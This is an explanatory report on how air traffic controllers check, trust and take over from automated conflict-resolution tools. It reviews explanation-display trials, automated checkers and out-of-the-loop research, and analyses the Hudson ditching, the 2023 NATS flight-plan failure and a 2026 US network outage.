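Part of the inconsistency comes from the personal advisories. The researchers had too few examples to train a reliable model of each controller, so they built the models from patterns in six attempts at each conflict. Most controllers had varied their solutions across those attempts. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the advice built to imitate them.

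Workload ratings differed significantly between types of advice in only one of the four conflicts, the Italian one at 134 degrees (*p* = 0.044). They rose as the advice became less personal, but no pairwise comparison was significant. With this many tests, one result at that level could easily be chance.

The most informative result came from splitting the controllers into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the one in the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the full text displayed, the closer half typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. In the same conflict in Sweden, both halves reduced the separation, by 1.1 and 3.2 miles.

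So controllers read the explanation and acted on it. They used it to see how well the advice suited their preferences, and adjusted the advice accordingly. But the optimised advisories all aimed for more than the 5-mile minimum, and the researchers included no deliberately wrong advice, so the trial cannot show whether the same text would help a controller catch an unsafe turn.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude from the project that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. This is true, but of little use to a controller who has to find out whether the system is doing the right thing. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report published on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, contains a more helpful thought experiment: if the automation works poorly, an explanation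 ought to lower acceptance.

### A trial with 21 controllers and students

In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays for ARTIMATION, another European project. The figures below are based on 11 experts and 10 students, as in the paper's detailed breakdown and results, although its abstract has those two numbers reversed. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers working in research or training.

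A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate plans over many generations, computed solutions to conflicts in advance. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, then drew their own solution and answered questions. The "black box" display showed only the new paths, the instructions and the minimum distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a "limit" solution for a controller who delayed.

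| Display | Understanding, experts (1–5) | Understanding, students (1–5) | Preferred by experts | Preferred by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Heat map | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| Storyboard | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0 | 1 of 10 |

Experts said the black box was simpler and let them decide sooner. One expert also liked the idea of the heat map. Critics of the heat map complained that it covered important information on the radar, but some students liked it because they could use it to find their own solutions.

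On one questionnaire item, participants rated whether they understood why the software had generated the solution. In hard scenarios the average score was 3.44 for all three displays, and in easy ones it was 4.33 for the black box and heat map and 4.22 for the storyboard. The black box, which gave no reasons, scored at least as high as the two displays designed to give them. Participants may have worked out the reason for a turn by looking at the traffic, which is quite plausible in easy scenarios, or people may report understanding whenever a solution looks sensible. In either case, the rating is poor evidence that participants could have spotted a faulty solution.

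(Brain recordings pointed in another direction. An index that the researchers associate with acceptance was higher for experts with the storyboard than with the black box, but the difference was not statistically significant.)

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out of decisions under severe time pressure and using them in training, in planning and in reviews after the event. That seems right for the displays they tested, but it does not rule out shorter explanations. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that in urgent cases it would be enough to give the separation an advisory aims for, which is a single number, like the minimum descent rate in the example above.

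### When controllers ask for reasons

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. They asked about eleven situations in which a controller might want an explanation of an advisory. All eight controllers wanted one when writing a report, and seven wanted one when justifying a decision to a supervisor, although as a group the controllers ranked these among their least important goals. Only half wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the software. One said he or she mostly didn't need an explanation after rejecting an advisory.

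When the advisory matched their own assessment, seven of the eight participants saw no need for an explanation. Skipping it saves time, but if the assessment and the advisory both fail to account for the same aircraft, the two will match and the controller will have no reason to ask. Several participants suggested explanations on demand, such as a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic. This would work well when the controller disagrees with the advisory, but warnings about a thin margin or old data would have to appear automatically.

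Highlighting relevant traffic is also one of two techniques that Project Bluebird has tried. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier paper from the project, *Towards Transparent AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). For the later paper, controllers thought aloud while watching the software agents Hawk and Falcon work in a simulator. When an aircraft was selected, the screen marked the other aircraft that limited the agent's choices. With Falcon, it also showed the agent's complete plans. Hawk has no plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of recent clearances.

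The markings revealed a weakness in Hawk. It had treated a slower aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate it takes 25 minutes to gain 5 miles, and the controllers judged that the slower aircraft had never mattered. They could see the mistake because the aircraft was marked on the screen. An aircraft that Hawk wrongly ignored would have no marking, and a controller would have to notice that the marking was missing.

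Falcon's display showed more, and the controllers found it harder to interpret. They also lost confidence in an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, even when they could clearly see what it was doing. These findings are preliminary and come from observation, without a count of the errors controllers caught or missed. But they support short displays built around something controllers already look for, such as which other aircraft matter.

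### Independent automated checks

Software can also check the plan before the controller sees it. AISA, a European research project that ended in November 2022, built a system that could do part of this. It stored the traffic situation as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as which aircraft is in which sector. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the system combined these facts with rules. According to Johannes Kepler University Linz's *AISA*, machine learning would make predictions, while a reasoning engine would draw conclusions from all the data and explain them. The project set out to explore how far such a system could detect false machine-learning estimates.

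Tomislav Radišić, one of the researchers, gave CORDIS an example in which a tool predicts a conflict and the knowledge graph shows that there may not be one. This would spare the controller a false alarm. Finding a conflict that the tool has missed would be more valuable and is probably harder, because there is no alert to examine. Radišić said that the system worked as expected in simulations with controllers, without lapses in its situational awareness. But according to the project's official report on CORDIS, the conflict-detection module needed further research, although it identified errors well.

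A check like this adds less when it uses the same data as the planner. Suppose the planner produces 2 bad plans in every 100 and the checker catches 90% of them, so that 0.2 per 100 get through. Now suppose that half of the bad plans result from errors in data the checker also uses, such as a missing level that a controller gave by voice and never entered. If the checker misses all of these and still catches 90% of the rest, 1.1 per 100 get through, and a checker with perfect logic would still miss 1.

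Adding a checker can let more bad plans through if controllers relax. In the same example, a controller who catches 60% of bad plans without the checker lets through 0.8 per hundred. If the same controller looks less carefully after seeing a green tick, and catches only 20% of the bad plans the checker missed, 0.88 per hundred get through. If the tick came with a list of what the checker had tested, and from which data, the controller would at least know where to look.

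A second program from a different supplier does not solve this if both programs use the same flight plans and clearances, but a separate source of data might. Many airliners transmit the level the crew has selected on the autopilot, and a checker could compare it with the level in the plan. If the controller has cleared the aircraft to 34,000 feet by voice and the planner still has 36,000, the pilot's selection will reveal the difference before the aircraft starts to climb or descend.

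## Taking over after the automation fails

A controller who rejects one bad plan can still use the software for the next conflict, but if the software fails, the controller has to take back all its work for every aircraft in the sector. Psychologists call operators "out of the loop" when they have been watching automation and no longer know the situation well enough to take over quickly.

### Five steps in a takeover

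Suppose software issues clearances by data link while a controller supervises. The software turns one aircraft 30 degrees to the right so that it passes behind another, and is due to turn it back four minutes later. After two minutes the software stops. The controller now sees an aircraft flying steadily away from its route, with nothing on the screen to show why it turned or when it has to be turned back.

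| Step | What delays it | After an obvious shutdown | If the tool keeps producing wrong plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Attention has moved to other work | Seconds, with an alarm | Minutes, or never |
| Work out what the automation was doing | The controller did not choose the plans | Find the unfinished ones | Also find the ones that were wrong |
| Rebuild the traffic picture | Many aircraft, few of them familiar | Use radar and flight data | First decide which data to believe |
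| Choose an action | Lack of practice, little time | Solve the conflict by hand | Also decide whether to use the tool again |
| Carry it out | One radio frequency, slow pilots | Issue the clearance | Also reverse earlier clearances |

These steps reduce the time left for judgement. In the earlier head-on example, the controller had 133 seconds to order a 30-degree turn. If it takes 15 seconds to notice the failure, 20 to work out what the software was doing and 45 to rebuild the picture (all assumed figures), only 53 seconds are left to find a solution.

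In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) traces poor takeovers to three causes: people stop monitoring a system that has always worked, they don't understand what it is doing, and they lose the skills it has replaced. The second cause arises partly because people remember actions they chose better than actions they only watched. For example, a controller who had ordered an aircraft to turn off its route would probably remember that it needed to come back.

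Automation can also change where controllers look. In an American simulation of en-route control, controllers were less aware of the situation when they had more automation, and the second controller looked less at the radar and more at the tool's display. Yet when expert observers saw any difference in performance, they judged that controllers did better with more automation. A supervisor watching an ordinary shift would therefore not notice the loss of awareness.

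### Obvious and hidden failures

An obvious failure is easy to notice, but the later steps in taking over can still go wrong. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after its airspeed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues cite the crash as a sign that crews were poorly prepared for such disconnections.

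A tool that keeps producing plausible plans is harder to handle because the controller has to infer that it has failed. Suppose 2% of its plans are normally bad, but in one shift out of a thousand it develops a fault that makes half of them bad. After the controller catches one bad plan, the chance that the tool has this fault is only about 2%, so switching it off would nearly always be a mistake.

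If the fault is real, after ten plans the controller will on average have caught three bad ones and missed two. The three caught are strong evidence of a fault, but the seven that looked fine are evidence against it. Together they put the chance of a fault at about 58%. At one plan every two minutes, this takes 20 minutes.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She also warned that automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for the fault's effects until it can no longer do so. Air traffic planning software might do this by repeatedly adjusting the headings of aircraft that drift because its wind data are wrong. Each adjustment would look sensible, so the designer would have to make the software report when it was correcting headings unusually often.

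### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. Two of these tasks are checking that the automation works and taking over when it doesn't. She was writing mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from flight decks.

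Her main argument is that automation removes the practice these tasks require. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so after years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal.

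The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A controller may not need that long, but an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers more than 110 nautical miles in 15 minutes.

In her view, monitoring doesn't keep people prepared to take over. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They also can't check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly if it works faster and weighs more factors than they can.

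Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on skills that operators had learned by running the plants manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Air traffic control could face the same problem. The first controllers to supervise a planning tool will have separated aircraft by hand for years, so a successful trial with them would not show how well people trained alongside the tool would take over if it failed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

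### Routine gains and losses at failure

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument by automating a navigation task and then making the automation fail. They used an expert system, a program that applies coded expert knowledge. Low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what was happening, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people kept while the system worked was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

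In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the software does more of the work or takes on later stages, such as choosing the action. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a measure tends to rise with the degree of automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
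|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 (not significant) |

Wickens calls the pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. But tau measures the direction and consistency of a trend, not its size, so a value of −0.34 does not mean that performance was 34% worse. The researchers chose this method because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

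They also looked separately at six experiments comparing automation that only analysed the situation with automation that helped choose the action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four reported no manual performance after a failure, so it is not a strong reason to let controllers choose their own solutions.

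Wickens describes an experiment in which some people steered a simulated robotic arm manually, some followed a guidance line, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice with perfect automation and six fault-free trials, participants faced a seventh in which wrong coordinates led the arm into a table and a proximity warning failed. Routine performance was best with the autopilot, but the people supervising it responded worst to the fault. The guidance line added little risk when the automation failed, although it improved routine performance less.

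These experiments mostly test Bainbridge's point about losing track of the situation. They provide much less evidence about how people lose skills over years, because a student who learned the task that morning has no long-established skill to lose.

### Whether the effect holds for experts

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments in the combined analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with en-route controllers had a tau of zero on every measure in the analysis. But its conflict aid left controllers to find the solutions, so the experiment does not show how they would cope after losing a tool that chose solutions for them.

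In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation makes expert operators worse at handling a failure, using a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. The automation helped the crews follow procedures. Crews with more automation handled a failure no worse, and their situation awareness appeared to improve.

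Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested a fault in the plant, not a failure of the automation. A valve had failed to close, but the software kept working, and more help from working software could well make a plant fault easier to handle. The awareness test covered which readings were important, not what they currently showed. With eight crews per condition, the study might also have missed a real difference, and the operators' own ratings did point to out-of-the-loop problems.

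Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). The objection about the valve is strong, because a takeover test has to remove the tool or make it wrong. But the objection only makes the nuclear result less relevant and does not add evidence that experts suffer the effect. Wickens and colleagues also consider the question open for complex work.

### When a conflict-resolution aid fails

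Wickens describes an experiment by Fitri Trapsilawati that comes closest to using an AI plan. In it, 48 people with air traffic control experience used a simulated aid that recommended solutions to conflicts, and they could accept or refuse each recommendation. The aid worked perfectly for several blocks of traffic, then recommended steering an aircraft into the path of another.

When the aid worked, participants resolved conflicts 13.7% better than by hand, with 46.4% less workload. When it first failed, their performance dropped considerably. Half of them also had a side view of the aircraft's heights and paths, which reduced the drop by 30%.

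This display showed the kind of information that the faulty plans had overlooked, so it may not help as much with other faults, such as an old clearance in the database. The participants also had to reject only one bad recommendation. Taking over a sector after months of relying on the aid would probably be harder.

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* that imperfect aids help in both light and heavy traffic if they are reliable enough. A conference paper by Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) reported benefits for both novices and professional controllers. However, an average benefit can hide a poor response to the first failure, because an experiment includes many conflicts but only one first failure.

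Torsi and colleagues (2025) describe CODA, a European project in which software estimates a controller's workload from traffic data and bodily signals, and takes over tasks when it predicts that the workload will be too high. In preliminary simulations, controllers reported lower workload in heavy traffic and detected conflicts faster than without CODA. But these results compare a working CODA with no CODA, so they don't show what happens when it fails. If it fails after taking over tasks, those tasks will return to a controller whose workload was already predicted to be too high.

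### The capacity trap

A tool that reduces the work per aircraft can give controllers time to spare at the same traffic level, or it can let managers assign each controller more traffic. If managers assign more traffic, controllers may have more aircraft than they can handle if the tool fails.

There are strong reasons to automate air traffic control. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists possible staffing reductions among the pressures for automation. Aviation Today (2018) described the FAA's new decision tools as a way to help controllers manage more traffic. The GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, reports that the FAA had 13,164 controllers at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, 6% fewer than in 2015. Flights rose by about 10% between 2015 and 2024.

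Suppose each aircraft needs 4 seconds of a controller's attention per minute without the tool, so the controller can handle at most 15 aircraft. The tool cuts this to 2.5 seconds, which raises the capacity to 24. If the tool fails with 21 aircraft in the sector, the work jumps from 52.5 seconds per minute to 84.

The controller asks neighbouring sectors to stop sending traffic, but aircraft already near the boundary keep arriving for 5 minutes. Each flight takes 14 minutes to cross the sector, so 1.5 aircraft leave per minute. In the table, the controller is assumed to spend the first 2 minutes only on rebuilding the traffic picture and to leave all other work from those minutes for later.

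| Minutes after the failure | Aircraft in the sector | Overdue work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | None |
| 2 | 21 | 168 s |
| 5 | 21 | 240 s |
| 9 | 15 | 288 s |
| 14 | 7 or 8 | 213 s |
| 19 | 0 | None |

The overdue work keeps growing until the ninth minute, and the controller catches up only as the last aircraft leaves. If one of the overdue jobs is resolving the head-on conflict from the earlier example, the two aircraft will lose separation after less than four minutes.

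In practice the controller would do urgent jobs first and drop optional ones, such as shortening routes, and a colleague might help. But the example assumes that work grows in proportion to the number of aircraft. Conflicts arise between pairs, and 21 aircraft make 210 pairs, twice as many as 15 do. Finding and solving conflicts by hand could therefore take longer than the times in the table.

### Preparing controllers to take over

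Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, which keeps their skill and their knowledge of the current situation in use. She based this proposal on reasoning and had not tested it. A half-hour session takes up about 6% of an eight-hour shift, but in the example, managers would first have to reduce the traffic in the sector from 21 aircraft to 15 or fewer. They would be tempted to schedule sessions at night, when controllers would practise handling only easy traffic.

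**Failure drills in simulators.** Instructors can make the tool fail in simulated heavy traffic without endangering anyone. Wickens argues that the first failure is the hardest because nobody expects it, and a drill could let controllers experience it in training. None of the 18 experiments in the combined analysis gave participants this kind of training, so they don't show how much it helps. Instructors can't simulate faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of responses to particular failures. She warned against making the real automation fail more often for practice, because operators would stop trusting it.

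Drills would take little of the controllers' own time compared with the other resources they need. Eight hours of drills a year for each of the FAA's 13,164 controllers would come to about 105,000 hours. At an assumed 1,600 working hours a year, that is the work of 66 people, or 0.5% of the workforce.

FAA officials and four of the five industry stakeholders who discussed the matter told GAO that the agency has had trouble providing enough instructors and simulators. Officials also said that short-staffed facilities may be reluctant to release experienced controllers to teach at the academy. GAO was examining the training of new controllers, but refresher drills would probably compete for some of the same people and equipment.

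New applicants take two to six years to become fully certified, so a facility cannot quickly replace controllers it sends to train others. In 2023 government inspectors found 20 of 26 critical facilities below 85% of the FAA's desired staffing level. Facilities this short of staff could easily postpone drills. During the pandemic, many facilities stopped or slowed on-the-job training to keep the service running.

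**Keeping traffic within manual capacity** avoids the trap, provided the limit leaves some spare time. With 15 aircraft, the controller in the example has no time to catch up after rebuilding the mental picture of the traffic. With 12, manual work takes 48 seconds of each minute. Two minutes of rebuilding leave 96 seconds of overdue work, which the controller can clear in another 8 minutes without turning traffic away.

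With a limit of 12 aircraft, a centre loses the extra capacity that may have justified buying the tool. Controllers would still have a lower workload, and airlines might get better routes. The centre could allow more aircraft when a second controller is ready to help, but it would have to keep that person available.

Software that detects a problem early could hand over gradually, by warning the controller and continuing to work while traffic falls. In the example, neighbouring sectors need 5 minutes to stop the flow, and the number of aircraft takes another 6 minutes to fall from 21 to 12. The software would have to work safely for 11 minutes after the warning. That might be possible if a weather feed stops, but not if a server crashes or the plans are wrong.

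Designers can prepare for a sudden software crash by testing every plan against a simulated 15-minute radio failure, as Mallard does. A plan that passes should also remain safe during a software crash of the same length, if the forecast is right. This makes some routes longer and some flight levels less efficient, but it gives the controller time to rebuild a picture of the traffic before acting. For failures too fast for people to handle, Bainbridge advised making the safe response automatic, or not building the process if that was impossible and failure would be unacceptable.

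The robotic-arm experiment and the combined analysis support keeping the operator involved in choosing actions, though with little evidence from experts. This can also maintain skill, because the controller keeps solving conflicts. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber considered intermediate degrees of automation as a way to keep the operator involved. But Onnasch's team found no level of automation that gave the benefits without adding risk when the automation fails, and giving the controller more work reduces the capacity gained.

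Keeping people involved can also add work without much benefit. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. One compromise would let controllers solve conflicts more than five minutes away and use the software for closer ones. They would practise when they have time to think, but would depend on the software for the conflicts that leave the least time to take over.

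## Emergencies and outages: what operators did when the plan or the data failed

When equipment or data are missing or unreliable, operators fall back on simpler procedures, which engineers call working in a degraded mode. AI planners do not yet separate live traffic, so the evidence on how controllers cope has to come from failures that no AI planner caused. An airliner lost both engines over New York in 2009, Britain's flight-plan system stopped in 2023, and the American air traffic network became unstable in November 2026. Each time, people had to choose a new plan with incomplete information, in anything from three and a half minutes to several hours.

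### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 took off from New York's LaGuardia airport with 155 people on board. At about 2,800 feet it hit a flock of geese, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the radio exchanges second by second.

The controller could see the aircraft's position, height and speed on radar and could find out which runways were free. The captain told him 22 seconds after the bird strike that both engines had failed, but the controller could not tell how far the aircraft would glide. The captain could judge that much better from the flight deck, although at first he did not know whether an engine would restart.

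The controller gave the captain a heading back to LaGuardia and told the tower there to stop departures. He then offered one runway after another:

| Runway offered | Seconds after the bird strike (approximate) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 54 | The captain refused and mentioned the Hudson River |
| LaGuardia 31 | 80 | The captain refused |
| LaGuardia 4 | 95 | The captain doubted he could reach any runway, and asked about Teterboro in New Jersey |
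| Teterboro 1 | 130 | The captain had agreed to try Teterboro, but now refused |
| Newark | 162 | No reply |

The controller used his time well, although none of these offers worked. Each offer took only a few seconds. When the captain refused, the controller did not argue or ask for reasons, and after the second refusal he asked what the captain needed. He also arranged the Teterboro runway himself, so the crew did not have to make that call. Arranging it took about 18 seconds, in which an airliner gliding at 200 knots loses roughly 350 feet.

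The captain landed on the Hudson about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and everybody survived.

Investigators later used a simulator to have pilots try to return to an airport. Pilots who turned back immediately after losing thrust landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs. They succeeded in 2 of 6 attempts at LaGuardia's runway 22, 5 of 7 at runway 13, and 1 of 2 at Teterboro. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, to allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise the problem and decide what to do, and did not land successfully.

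One run is weak evidence, but rough arithmetic supports the result. At 200 knots, an aircraft flies almost 2 nautical miles in 35 seconds. If it is heading away from the runway, it has to cover that distance again on the way back. An airliner might plausibly glide 17 feet forward for every foot of height it loses, so from 3,000 feet it could cover 8.4 nautical miles. The delay uses up nearly half of that, not counting the turn itself.

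The immediate return was a good plan only for someone who already knew, at the moment of the bird strike, that neither engine would recover. The simulator pilots could act on that knowledge, but the real crew had to find this out by checking the engines and trying to restart them, and while they did so it became too late to return. Anyone who tests an AI planner on recorded emergencies should give it only the information that was available at each second, and its plan should include time for a person to read it and act.

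An aircraft that tried to return to LaGuardia and fell short would have crashed into a dense city, whereas the river was long, flat and close to boats. Nearly half the simulated returns failed even with an immediate turn. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

### The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, the NATS program that receives flight plans from the rest of Europe failed, but NATS's radar and radios kept working. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, traced the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

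EUROCONTROL's central system collects airlines' plans and sends each one to NATS about four hours before the flight enters British airspace. The NATS program then extracts the British part of the route. For this flight, it found the entry point, then looked for the end of the British part by searching the airline's plan for the next listed point beyond the border, which was Deauville in Normandy. Deauville shares the code DVL with Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the flight would pass much earlier. The program picked Devil's Lake, which placed the end of the British section thousands of miles before its start.

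The program could not process this result, so it stopped. Its designers had built it to stop in such cases so that it would not pass misleading data to controllers. A backup took over and also stopped, because it ran the same logic on the same plan. The backup would have helped if the fault had been a broken machine. The sequence took less than 20 seconds.

NATS still had two ways of getting flight plans to controllers. Another system already held the plans for flights due in the next four hours, so controllers could work normally until about 12:30. Staff could also type in new plans by hand, but only at about 60 an hour, whereas the program normally handled several hundred an hour. Typing in one busy hour's plans would have taken five hours or more.

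A controller can see an aircraft on radar without having its flight plan, but then has to ask the pilot for the route, work out which sector comes next and telephone the controller there. This is a nuisance with one aircraft, but with 15 the controller would have no time left to keep them apart. NATS therefore had to limit traffic to what people could process by hand.

Traffic managers could wait for a repair or cut traffic early. The stored plans covered four hours, but managers had less time than that to decide if they wanted to hold flights on the ground. A flight due to enter British airspace at 12:30 after two hours in the air had to take off at 10:30, which left them only about two hours to decide whether to hold it. They had even less time for longer flights.

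Cutting traffic when the program stopped at 8:32 would have been premature, because a restart might have fixed it within minutes. NATS restricted traffic later that morning, before the stored plans ran out. Engineers restored the program at 14:27, nearly two hours after the plans had run out, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

The review was more critical of the repair. A more senior engineer, on call at home, could not log in remotely and had to travel to the site. Staff did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. An earlier call might have got the program running before the stored plans ran out, which would have helped passengers more than any choice about how to ration traffic.

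### The American outage of November 2026

In the American outage, radar and radio worked only some of the time, which is in some ways harder to handle than a complete failure. It began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, when a flood of messages overloaded old equipment in the FAA's telecommunications network. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the rate as 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Service became unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres and at several facilities that handle traffic near airports. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds remained available.

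En-route centres reach distant aircraft through remote transmitters, which they connect to over telecommunications lines. A network fault can therefore cut a controller off from a pilot even when the transmitter and the aircraft's radio both work. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, called the event a "rolling outage", which affects one centre, eases and then affects another.

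The FAA's command centre ordered a nationwide ground stop at 3:54 p.m., according to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*. Nobody knew the cause yet, and officials had not publicly ruled out an attack. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, thought all the centres were affected. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air.

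American Airlines told CBS News that those aircraft could continue to their destinations (*FAA ground stop halts flights at DFW and Dallas Love Field airports*). Controllers and pilots landed them using the systems that still worked. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that at least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m. Pratidin Time, an Indian news outlet, reports that fewer than 400 aircraft were still airborne by the time of the government's evening briefing.

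L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, stabilised it by blocking the two places the flood seemed to come from, a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

Claims that controllers used backup radios remain unconfirmed. Experts quoted by the Associated Press listed other means of communication that are generally available, including satellite phones on many aircraft, direct radio contact between pilots, and light signals from control towers. Their comments do not establish that anyone used these that afternoon.

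Early reports contained conflicting figures, mostly because they counted different things:

| Question | Figures | Probable reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| When did it start? | 3:30, 3:36 or 3:54 p.m. | The FAA rounds the start of the fault to 3:30, Duffy gave 3:36, and the order to stop departures came at 3:54 |
| How many centres? | All, or 17 of 22 | Duffy's first post said all, and the FAA counted 17 later |
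| How many aircraft in the air? | About 3,000 or 3,500 | CBS News counted only aircraft bound for US airports, at 3:30 p.m. |
| How many cancellations? | 9,132 or 12,462 | The higher figure, from the FAA, covers all operators. Its count for major airlines alone is 9,082 |

The FAA also cautioned that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation that day.

By early December, everyone involved traced the flood to a router installation but disagreed about what had gone wrong. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The router's manufacturer said the device had worked as the installer configured it. On 1 December, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee that a technician had forced the installation through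 on a faulty fibre line, which set off a flood on the backup copper line. Duffy told a Senate panel the next day that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, which created a "loop of data". WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* reports both officials' testimony.

These accounts could all be partly right. Some routers pass certain messages to every connected line. If those lines form a loop, the copies come back and the router sends them out again, so a small mistake can fill the whole network. A wrong setting, an incompatible neighbouring device or a broken main line could each help to create such a loop. Duffy said at the same hearing that L3Harris had not yet given the Transportation Department its logs of the outage, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. The cause may therefore stay unclear for some time.

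### Stopping traffic as a decision

A ground stop holds aircraft that meet some criterion at their departure airport. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) gives the examples of all departures to San Francisco and all departures that would enter a particular sector. A ground stop overrides every other traffic measure, and nobody may release an aircraft from it without the approval of whoever ordered the stop.

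On 13 November the FAA could therefore have stopped only the flights that would pass through unstable centres. Five of the 22 centres turned out to be unaffected, and a narrower stop might have prevented thousands of cancellations. But at 3:54 p.m. nobody knew which five, and in a rolling outage a centre that works now may fail before the next aircraft arrives. Like the immediate return to LaGuardia, the narrower stop depended on information that people acquired only afterwards.

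Each minute of waiting also put more people in the air. If aircraft across the country were taking off at an assumed rate of 30 a minute, about 540 flights would have departed in the 18 minutes between Duffy's time of 3:36 p.m. and the order, adding to the traffic that controllers had to handle with unreliable radar. Holding an aircraft at the gate needs no radar and very little communication.

A ground stop reduces controllers' workload slowly. Nearly all the 3,500 aircraft still needed a controller for at least part of their flight, and some were still in the air at the evening briefing. For the first hour, a controller in an unstable centre probably had almost as many aircraft as before. The decision therefore had to come early, and a ground stop alone cannot make a planning tool safe if the tool fails during heavy traffic.

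Stopping flights also creates a backlog. When the FAA lifted the order, thousands of crews wanted to leave at the same time, and the network had only just recovered. The approval rule prevents airports from restarting on their own. Duffy said charter flights with 60 to 100 passengers would go before smaller aircraft.

The case for stopping depends on having somewhere safe to wait. Aircraft on the ground can wait safely, and so can most trains. Flight 1549 could not, because without engine power it could not hold its height while the pilot decided what to do. Other aircraft in the air can wait by circling, but only while their fuel lasts and a controller can keep them apart.

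### What the three responses had in common

In all three cases, people reduced the amount of new work first and then looked after whoever they could not turn away.

| | Flight 1549 | Britain, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce demand | Hold LaGuardia's departures | Limit flights to what staff can process | Hold all departures |
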